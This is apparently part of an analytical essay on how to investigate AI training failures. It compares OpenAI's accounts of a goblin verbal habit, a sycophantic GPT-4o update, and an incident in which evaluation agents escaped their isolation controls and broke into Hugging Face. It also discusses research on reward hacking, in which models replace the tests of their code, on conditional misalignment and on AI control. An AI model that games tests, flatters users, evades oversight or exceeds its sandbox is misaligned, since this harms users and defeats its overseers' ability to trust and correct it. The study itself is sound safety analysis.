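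It is much harder to find out whether the analyses reduce harm. Suppose a serious mistake has a 1 percent chance of happening in a hospital each year. After such a mistake, a hospital that does a useless analysis still has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding a repeat for ten years, so its managers could easily believe the analysis worked. Even if analyses halved the risk, a hundred hospitals that did them would have about five repeats over ten years, compared with about ten in a hundred hospitals that didn't, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Weak recommendations are a good reason to doubt the usual practice, but they don't show that a careful analysis would fail too.

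### What carries over to trained models

Harm from a machine-learning system also clearly requires several failures. Multiple factors combine in training to produce a bad policy, and before it hurts anyone, testers have to miss the problem, managers have to approve the release, and whatever monitors the deployed system has to fail. The distinction between outer and inner failures concerns only training, so a laboratory could classify a failure correctly and still overlook why nobody caught the policy before release.

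Perrow and Leveson describe accidents in which no part is broken, and the CoinRun failure fits that description rather well. The reward function, the level generator and the optimizer each worked as their designers intended, but together they produced an agent that ran past the coin. A developer who tested each component separately would find nothing wrong.

Rasmussen's problem also applies to machine learning. The search for a cause can continue from a model's starting parameters to its pretraining text and the people who wrote it, but a company will usually stop at the part it can change. The search can also stop at "inductive bias", though this catch-all term lacks one of the qualities Hollnagel describes, a link to a known part of the system.

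Machine-learning failures are easier to investigate than crashes in one respect, because a laboratory can repeat a training run with one factor changed. Columbia's investigators could fire foam at a wing panel, but they could not fly the shuttle again without the foam strike. Duphily describes failures that never recur, so engineers can't tell whether the fault was in the spacecraft part or the test equipment. When engineers can't find the exact cause, they may replace every component that could have been responsible. This may fix the problem, but it doesn't show which component was at fault. A laboratory that changes the reward, the data and the optimizer at once can't tell which change mattered either, but it can go back and change them one at a time.

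Mishra and colleagues did this when they trained models on the same questions with the options either shuffled or fixed. They could tell from the results that the fixed position made the difference, without relying on analogy or witness interviews. Where such a comparison is possible, it provides better evidence about training than the Columbia board could have had about NASA.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently, so comparing one run that uses the original reward with one that uses a corrected reward isn't enough. Suppose that correcting the reward lowers the share of failed runs from 90 to 60 percent. Ten runs with each reward would give nine failures and six on average, a gap that chance could easily produce. Forty with each would give 36 and 24, which is fairly convincing, but that takes 80 training runs. A laboratory may be able to do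 that many with a small model, but hardly with its largest one. It would then have to experiment on smaller versions, which may generalize differently.

The comparison also tests only the factor that somebody thought to change. Investigators need good records of the original run to choose that factor, just as they do after a crash. Duphily warns that an engineer who loosens a bolt without first checking its tightness will never know whether it was tight. Nautiyal had a similar problem when tracing a planted habit, because the model's original responses were missing from the logs. A laboratory that saves the responses, the random seeds and regular copies of the parameters can test explanations that nobody thought of during training.

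Finally, although a laboratory can retrain a model, it can't replay the decisions its staff made. If reviewers ignored a warning because of a launch date, nobody can repeat the launch with more patient managers to see whether the reviewers would have listened. To study those decisions, investigators have to rely on the kinds of evidence the Columbia board used, such as interviews, old documents and comparisons with organizations that did better.

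## Three published investigations

OpenAI has published its own investigations of three failures: a chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins, an update that made a chatbot flatter users, and a break-in at another company. It makes claims about what training rewarded, how the behaviour spread, and why nobody stopped it in time. The evidence for these claims varies greatly, even within a single account.

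### The goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

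The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and staff looked again. The goblins were concentrated in conversations with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be playful, wise and unapologetically nerdy. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. They therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

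OpenAI reasoned that if the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the goblins would have appeared more evenly. But a prompt that asks for nerdy playfulness could bring out a link between nerds and goblins that the model had learned from internet text. The goblins could then appear unevenly even if later training had never rewarded that link.

The training rewards provided better evidence. OpenAI had used a special reward signal during reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

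Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both more goblins and higher scores. But an answer with a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing each goblin with a duller noun and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or the playfulness of the rest of the answer. OpenAI does not report such a test, the number of datasets, or the size of the score differences.

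It is also hard to point to an output that the reward scored wrongly. One "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, as OpenAI admits, so a careful rater judging answers one at a time might have approved them all. The problem was how often the goblins appeared. The usual standards for correct feedback apply to single outputs, so a rater who follows them can miss a fault that exists only across thousands of outputs.

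### From one personality to the next model

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it can't directly explain the one-third of goblin mentions that appeared without the prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without it. The absolute rates could still have been very different. For example, a rise from 1 to 4 percent of answers with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.04 percent without it would fit this description.

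OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. This is plausible, given the experiments with insecure code. But another part of the training run that favoured creatures could have raised both rates together. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as training examples. If those outputs mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, and its outputs may in turn become examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

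This reuse makes the failure hard to classify. When an earlier model put a goblin in an ordinary answer, it was generalizing badly from rewards it had received under a different prompt. Once that answer became a training example for the next model, the feedback that model received was incorrect because it favoured goblins in ordinary answers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often, which OpenAI attributes to retiring the personality. The drop confirms that the Nerdy prompt increased goblin mentions, but it would have happened whatever had caused the underlying tendency.

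GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause of the problem. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI does not make clear whether GPT-5.5 also trained with the Nerdy reward or learned the habit only from its training examples. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction there not to mention creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction's exception, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex but does not change the model's parameters.

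People noticed the goblins by reading the answers, since no evaluation or training metric had flagged the problem. The count in November showed that the words had become more common, but nobody traced the increase to a cause until GPT-5.4 was out and GPT-5.5 was in training.

### What "root cause" referred to

OpenAI uses the phrase "root cause" twice. It describes the concentration of goblins among Nerdy users as the first connection to the root cause, and it explains that GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the root cause. Both times, the phrase seems to mean the reward for the Nerdy personality. But in the same account, OpenAI also explains that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour and describes a loop in which the reward is only the first step.

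Other steps in that loop also pass the but-for test, at least roughly. GPT-5.5 would probably have mentioned goblins less in ordinary answers if the reward had been neutral about creatures, if the habit had appeared only under the Nerdy prompt in earlier models, or if staff had filtered the examples sooner. The reward stands out because it came first and because, in Hitchcock and Knobe's terms, accidentally rewarding goblins violated a norm.

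The reward was also something OpenAI could remove, so Rasmussen would have expected the search to stop there. The account doesn't explain why a signal for nerdiness came to favour goblins, or how the signal's designers might have noticed this earlier.

OpenAI attributed the habit to the reward, but it filtered the training data as well as removing the reward, because the data could now produce the habit without it. The reward is a reasonable explanation for how the goblins started, but the reused outputs may better explain why GPT-5.5 still had them. Since OpenAI made both changes together, a later model without goblins won't show which one was necessary.

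### A flattering update

The other, older ChatGPT case began on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

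OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found this explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one that followed on May 2, which reminded him of a good post-mortem after a computer outage.

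That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains GPT-4o with a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

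A calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless changes could add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 2 points higher than a flattering one, while the other signals score the flattering reply 2.5 points higher. Suppose also that two changes to training each move 10 percent of the total weight away from the primary signal.

| Weight of the primary signal | Candid reply's lead in total reward |
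|---|---|
| 70 percent, before the changes | 0.65 |
| 60 percent, after either change alone | 0.20 |
| 50 percent, after both | −0.25 |

A team that tests each change separately will see the candid reply win both times. With both changes in place, training favours flattery.

OpenAI's account is consistent with such an interaction but doesn't establish it. The individual changes had looked good on tests that didn't measure sycophancy, so one of them might have caused the problem on its own. The user ratings are the obvious candidate. OpenAI could have checked by training versions with each change removed in turn and measuring how much they flattered people, but it doesn't report doing this. Going back to the old version showed only that the cause was somewhere in the update.

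OpenAI also doesn't say how far the behaviour went beyond what users had rewarded. Users may have given a thumbs-up to answers that fuelled their anger, in which case the ratings would be at fault. Or they may have rewarded only mild praise, and the model's generalization from praise to fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive plans would have contributed to the failure.

### Why the checks missed it

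In its longer account, OpenAI answers many of the questions in CAST, Leveson's accident-investigation procedure, though it did not use CAST. The hazard was that ChatGPT would agree with people when it should have challenged them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release enforced that constraint.

| Part of the structure | What it did | Why that made sense at the time |
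|---|---|---|
| Training team | Added users' ratings as a reward | A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong |
| Automated evaluations | Generally gave good results | They covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Suggested that people liked the update | It measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use |
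| Expert testers | Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off | Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |
| People who approved the release | Went ahead | They gave favourable results from users more weight than subjective impressions |

The most serious flaw was that the new reward and the trial both measured whether users approved of an answer. An update that had learned to flatter people would therefore do better in the trial.

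The expert testers noticed something, but they could not block the update based on an impression. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and changed the process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before release and let some volunteers try certain updates early.

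A full CAST analysis would include more about the people who made the decision. OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but its account doesn't explain why their work hadn't reached the release process or whether anyone was under pressure to release the update that week. It would also help to know how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If this happened with most updates, ignoring the testers in April was a more understandable mistake than it seems in hindsight.

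### Does sycophancy come from preferences?

OpenAI explained why one version of GPT-4o flattered people more than the previous version did, but not why the previous version needed a reward to limit sycophancy. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. More recent work suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

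Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how rewards and the starting model combine. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief before this training. Let Δ be how much higher the average reward is for agreeing than for correcting the user, and let β be how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. If the push is weak, then

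change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · Δ

The sign of Δ determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, and p determines how much a given reward can change it. Suppose βΔ is 0.4. A model that agrees with false beliefs half the time will do so about 10 percentage points more often after training, whereas a model that agrees 2 percent of the time will do so only about 1 point more often. Because the two factors multiply, the increase can't be split into one part caused by the reward and another caused by the starting model.

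To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which are networks that imitate human raters. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This is good experimental evidence that the reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, although they were selecting replies and not training a model.

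They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. They did not test this idea, so it supports but does not confirm OpenAI's suspicion about user ratings.

People's preference for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human judgements. In all three, the two answers being compared were most often equally agreeable. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time. In Community Alignment, which samples raters from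 five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent.

Raters' preference for the more agreeable answer was also often largest where the user was right. Where the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, the preference reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt that raters simply like flattery.

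They also point out that a model could learn the wrong behavior even from sound ratings. If most users in the data make valid claims, raters will be right to reward agreement, and a model may learn that agreement earns reward in general. This would resemble CoinRun, with truth as the coin and agreement as the end of the level. Adding more data from users who are wrong would help, but better raters wouldn't, since the ratings are already sound.

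Rewards for a pleasant style can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasized or played down these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge emphasized them. Values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. In separate tests of 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, which makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

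### Before anyone asks for a preference

Another way to look for the origin of sycophancy is to measure it after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three tests on three small families of open models. The models already scored high after supervised fine-tuning, reaching at least 92 percent of their eventual score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

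The researchers also looked for a pattern in each network's activations that is associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it to a broadly similar degree on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests but doesn't prove that the fine-tuning examples caused the sycophancy.

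They also mention a limitation similar to the goblin case. Leading models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training. People's preferences in one company's training could therefore reach another company's model through examples that look ordinary.

Blank and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), they found that its sycophancy emerged during preference training. They trained the fine-tuned version of the model with six other preference methods, and every one produced at least as much sycophancy as the original method. Removing up to 60,000 examples chosen by data attribution had little effect on sycophancy, although the same filtering worked on other behaviours. Yang and colleagues had also found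 increases at this stage on all three tests, but they were small compared with the model's existing scores.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a good explanation for such disagreements: "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. The user either included a claim with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or objected only after the model had answered.

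All the models with only pretraining shifted towards a claim in the question, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But most of them kept their answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The versions with later training changed their answers much more often. On questions where they had been least certain, most of the released models abandoned correct answers more than half the time.

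Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model switches to the user's answer only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds toward that answer by at least the lead the model's own answer had. If the shift is 2, a model with a lead of 1 will switch and a model with a lead of 3 won't, though the claim influenced both equally. Later training made the leads roughly two to twenty times larger, so a released model can look less sycophantic than its pretrained version while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

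These results still don't identify preference training as the cause of models giving way in conversation. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training made them give way less. In OLMo 2, models gave way more after every stage. The models in the main experiments were all fairly small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

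If GPT-4o resembles these models, OpenAI and the researchers who look to earlier training could both be right. The new rewards may explain why GPT-4o became worse in April 2025, while pretraining and fine-tuning explain why it already had a tendency that the rewards could strengthen. As with Mackie's skin-cancer patient, which cause we identify depends on the comparison we make. Outsiders can't check either claim about GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released the versions between its training stages.

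### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious of the three failures happened in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped the controls that should have isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes a longer technical report, traces the behaviour partly to a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Complex forms of cheating became more common during that run, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorized communication began instead as a generalization from training in which they were allowed to cooperate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' motives with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)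 concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer included a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. OpenAI had also not applied its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these evaluations, and it says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

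### Experiments, correlations and the developer's word

The three investigations have different strengths. The goblin inquiry has the clearest evidence about a particular reward, and the GPT-4o account is the most informative about a release decision. Only the Hugging Face case had outside investigators.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creatures | Scores for answers to the same tasks, with and without creatures | Correlational |
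| The goblins spread from Nerdy training | Mentions rose together with and without the prompt | Correlational |
| Something in the April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | The behaviour changed when OpenAI changed the version | Comparison of two versions that differ in many ways |
| User ratings and a weaker primary signal were responsible | OpenAI's early assessment | Developer's word |
| Training reinforced the cheating behind the Hugging Face attack | Cheating increased during a training run | Correlational |
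| Unauthorized communication generalized from cooperative training | OpenAI's belief, after finding rare cases in training | Mostly the developer's word |
| Missing safeguards contributed to the attack | OpenAI tested the model again with protections from ChatGPT | Experimental |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | METR's analysis of their messages and written reasoning | Observation by outsiders |

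The clearest experiment in the table concerns safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Tests like this don't require retraining. To test the claims about rewards, OpenAI would have had to retrain a model with the suspected reward removed and everything else unchanged. It reports no such run in any of the three cases.

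Outsiders can't check even the correlations, because only OpenAI has the data. OpenAI has reason to be accurate, since its staff need the right diagnosis to fix the next model. But it also chooses what to measure and publish, and a faulty reward it has already removed would be easier for it to report than a problem with a training method it still uses.

In all three cases, somebody noticed a sign of trouble early, but OpenAI carried on. A safety researcher asked about goblins in November, testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o before its release, and a team saw agents communicating in May. The three accounts don't show how many other warnings staff were handling at the time, most of which may have been false alarms.

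METR could check some of what OpenAI believed about the Hugging Face attack, but its inquiry was limited. It had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To analyse them, it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

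After the attack became public, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst of them in depth. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to determine which motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, METR wants independent researchers to do this work or at least review it. METR's own inquiry could address only the motives, because the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope.

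## What the classification is for

Developers investigate a failure mainly to decide what to repair. If the feedback was bad, they can rewrite the scoring rule, instruct the raters differently or close a loophole in the tests. If the system generalized badly from good feedback, they need more varied training situations or a different learner. Rewriting the reward for the coin would not have helped the CoinRun agent. Training the boat on more courses with the same kind of points would probably have taught it to circle on those too.

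Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, defends the distinction for rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. He calls it a failure of outer alignment when a system is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and a failure of inner alignment when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. The distinction can help designers decide when to stop adjusting the reward. Once the reward rarely favours the wrong behaviour, he argues, they should leave it alone, because any other reward based on behaviour would probably make things worse, though they might still improve the training environment.

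However, Byrnes also expects rewards of this kind to make sufficiently capable systems badly misaligned. He defends the distinction for a kind of training he hopes developers will not rely on.

### Too much correction and too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that works somewhat like a human brain. The AGI has two learning algorithms. One learns how the world works, and the other adjusts what the system wants, so that its desires match the reward function more and more closely. Byrnes calls this adjustment sculpting.

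With too little sculpting, the system keeps desires that merely coincided with the reward in training, which results in goal misgeneralization. Too much sculpting leads to specification gaming, because the system's desires also fit the mistakes in the reward function. For example, if human approval counts towards the reward, the system might kidnap the raters' families to get their approval.

A wrong diagnosis can therefore do harm, because a repair for one problem can make the other worse. If the designers of the question-answering system that kidnapped people decide that it generalized badly, they might also train it in simulated situations where it could coerce people. If they keep the old scoring rule, that training will reward the kidnapping. If they instead blame the reward and stop all further updates, they may preserve whatever wrong desires the system already has.

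Stopping early would be a good compromise if systems learned the intended goal first and the loopholes later, but Byrnes doubts that they do. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed when they notice they've been misled. He is more interested in stopping only certain updates. In his account, people learn compassion from others who are physically present, and they mostly don't unlearn it when they could harm somebody far away without consequences.

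Byrnes has no plan for building this into an AI system. A system with too little sculpting might also end up with desires that depend on the order of its training, or apply a concept such as "human flourishing" badly in situations unlike any it has seen. One reader objected that the terms suggest a safe middle, when a system could have both problems at once. The argument is also hard to test on today's language models, because his design has a separate component for desires and those models have no obvious equivalent.

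### Classifying plans instead of failures

Shah agrees that different problems need different repairs, but he would stop sorting failures into outer and inner because most are mixtures. He thinks the distinction is more useful for planning how to build a safe system. His plan has three steps:

1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives good feedback on whatever the system does in a given situation.
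3. Find new situations in which the system would behave badly, and fix the problem by adding them to training or changing the architecture.

Building the feedback process resembles outer alignment, and searching for new situations resembles inner alignment. But the boundary depends on what the team counts as good feedback, as with the detector for deceptive plans. Even for planning, Shah would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" and instead discuss the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

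Alex Turner, who took part in the perfect-labels experiment as TurnTrout, thinks the distinction can also lead to bad plans. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what the designers want, training a system on it, and trying to make the system care about nothing else.

Suppose designers who want diamonds make a system care about how many diamonds an expert expects its plans to produce. The system then has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert, so the designers need an expert who can't be fooled. A system that cared about diamonds themselves would have no such reason. Turner adds that nobody knows how to write a safe objective of this kind, even for making diamonds or copying a strawberry. He also argues that people did not get their values by learning to care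 only about a perfect objective.

He compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. On this view, designers should ask what a system will learn from a reward, and it might still learn the right thing from a reward that describes their wishes badly. The opposite happened in the perfect-labels experiment, where a model learned to hack even though the filter approved only honest solutions.

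Turner and Byrnes disagree about how much mistakes in the reward ultimately matter. Turner doubts that agents will come to care mainly about their reward, while Byrnes expects learning to push a capable system towards exploiting it. Snapshots of o3 increasingly sided with the grader, which is some evidence for Byrnes's view, at least on coding tasks. But Turner's criticism is mostly about a strategy for building AI, and he grants that the distinction has some uses. Someone who rejects the strategy can still use the distinction to decide whether an agent needs a new reward or new levels.

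People also use the same words for different things. Chris Leong, who described the kidnapping system, thinks the confusion comes from applying terms meant for very general systems to narrow ones. The reward for a general system is clearly incomplete if it doesn't penalize kidnapping, but the designers of a question-answering program may feel they shouldn't have to mention it. He suggests that they decide explicitly which problems the reward should prevent and which they leave to the rest of training.

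A reply to Leong's post distinguishes between threats and proposals. As a threat, outer misalignment means a catastrophe caused by bad rewards, and inner misalignment means a catastrophe caused by the system pursuing the wrong goals, whether or not the rewards are bad. As a proposal, outer alignment means giving rewards that would lead to good results if the system maximized them as well as it could, and inner alignment means making sure the system tries to maximize them.

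Leong agreed that this was probably a better explanation than his own. It also allows developers to reduce a threat without carrying out the proposal with the matching name. For example, they can restrict and monitor a system whose goals they don't trust, an approach called AI control. The reply also answers part of Turner's objection, because the rewards only have to withstand the abilities of the actual system, rather than be safe for every imaginable system to maximize.

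### More than two places to look

Classifying failures helps people repair them only if each category needs a different repair, and two categories may be too few. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares describes two systems that both seem to care about making people happy during training. One has learned a faulty concept of happiness, and after release it locks people in cells and gives them opiates. The other never cared about happiness but had a mixture of goals that happened to produce kind behaviour in training, and after release it mostly pursues those goals instead.

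Soares argues that these problems need "pretty different" solutions, although people often call both goal misgeneralization. Designers would have to correct one system's concept and get the other system to care about a single concept in the first place. He adds that one system could have both problems. His readers disagreed about the classification. One would call the faulty concept a reward problem, and another thought the two cases differed only in degree.

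Engineers who debug ordinary reinforcement learning already use more categories. A chapter on failed projects in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists twelve possible causes of failure, including the reward, exploration, the simulator, how the agent observes its surroundings, and the evaluation method.

Yi-Yang's *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* takes a middle position. She still talks about root causes but allows a failure to have several, in the reward function, the training environment and the algorithm. In one of her examples, agents play simulated hide-and-seek. The seekers need a ramp, and the hiders learn to throw it out of the play area. People usually blame the reward, because it favoured this trick. Yi-Yang also blames the simulated physics, which should not have let the ramp leave the area.

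She also suggests that the designers could have improved CoinRun by giving more points for reaching the coin quickly, using an algorithm that explores more, or making the coin more prominent to the network. The speed bonus probably wouldn't have worked, since an agent that simply ran to the right would have earned it too. Listing possible causes is a good start, but they still need to be tested.

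Yi-Yang worries that her approach may amount to telling people to fix everything, which nobody has the resources to do, and she isn't sure where deception fits. A commenter objected that a list of root causes doesn't divide AI safety into parts whose solutions would together solve the whole problem. That is a fair criticism of the approach as a way to plan research, but it matters less to an investigator trying to explain a single failure.

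### When a repair works

A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was correct. For example, OpenAI could suppress the goblins in Codex with an instruction, although the lack of that instruction had not caused the habit.

*Steering RL Training*, a controlled experiment, shows that many different repairs can work on a failure with a known cause. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. In some runs, the model could replace the function that tested its code. It used this loophole to pass with a wrong solution in 0.09 percent of cases before training and about 79 percent afterwards. Models trained without the loophole did so in about 0 percent of cases, so the loophole was clearly necessary for the behavior.

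The researchers then left the loophole open and tried other ways to prevent the cheating.

| Repair | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| Penalize every answer that a perfect checker flags | About 0% |
| Leave out flagged answers when updating the model | 0.9% |
| Penalize answers when the network's activations resemble those seen during cheating | 0% |

Leaving out answers and adding a penalty based on activations both worked as repairs, but neither removed the loophole. A developer who tried only the penalty might conclude that the problem lay inside the network, while one who tried only leaving out answers might blame the training data.

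Cheating also increased slowly in some runs that left out the flagged answers, even though no successful cheat contributed to an update. The model could still earn reward for a correct answer that also replaced the test function, and the researchers suspect that this habit indirectly encouraged cheating. An investigator who checked only whether each solution was correct would have missed the habit.

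The prompts that permitted hacking in *Shallow Beliefs* are a less obvious example. They prevented wider misbehaviour, but that alone doesn't show why they worked. One possible explanation is that models misbehave more widely because they believe that hacking is wrong. However, documents teaching that hacking isn't wrong gave no such protection, although the model expressed that belief even under hostile questioning and in debates, and described its own hacks more favourably. The belief may have been too shallow to affect what the model learned, or the prompts may work in some other way.

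A repair can also hide a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for the broad misbehaviour that follows training on bad examples: mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt that made the bad behaviour acceptable. All three seemed to work on the usual test questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the questions resembled the training data.

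In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 25 percent were misaligned. Reducing the insecure code to 20 percent of the examples lowered this rate only to 22.3 percent.

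A harmless cue can trigger misalignment. After training on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Prompts that permit bad behaviour had a similar weakness, since later prompts of a similar form could bring the misbehaviour back even if they had the opposite meaning.

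Dubiński and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, so reinforcement learning may give different results. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. The remedies also reduced misbehaviour when the cues were present, so they may still be worth using. But developers should test a repaired model in situations that resemble the original training, because the standard questions may miss the remaining misbehaviour.

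### A procedure for investigators

An investigator with access to the training records can combine several checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | Main cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Score the logged training outputs again | Raters' time and complete logs | Whether the system had bad reasons for good outputs |
| Score the failing output with the original reward | Very little, if the reward function still runs | What caused the failure |
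| Retrain with corrected feedback | Several training runs | Whether a different learner would have ignored the original mistake |
| Keep the scoring rule and change the data or the learner | Several training runs for each alternative | What untested alternatives would have done |

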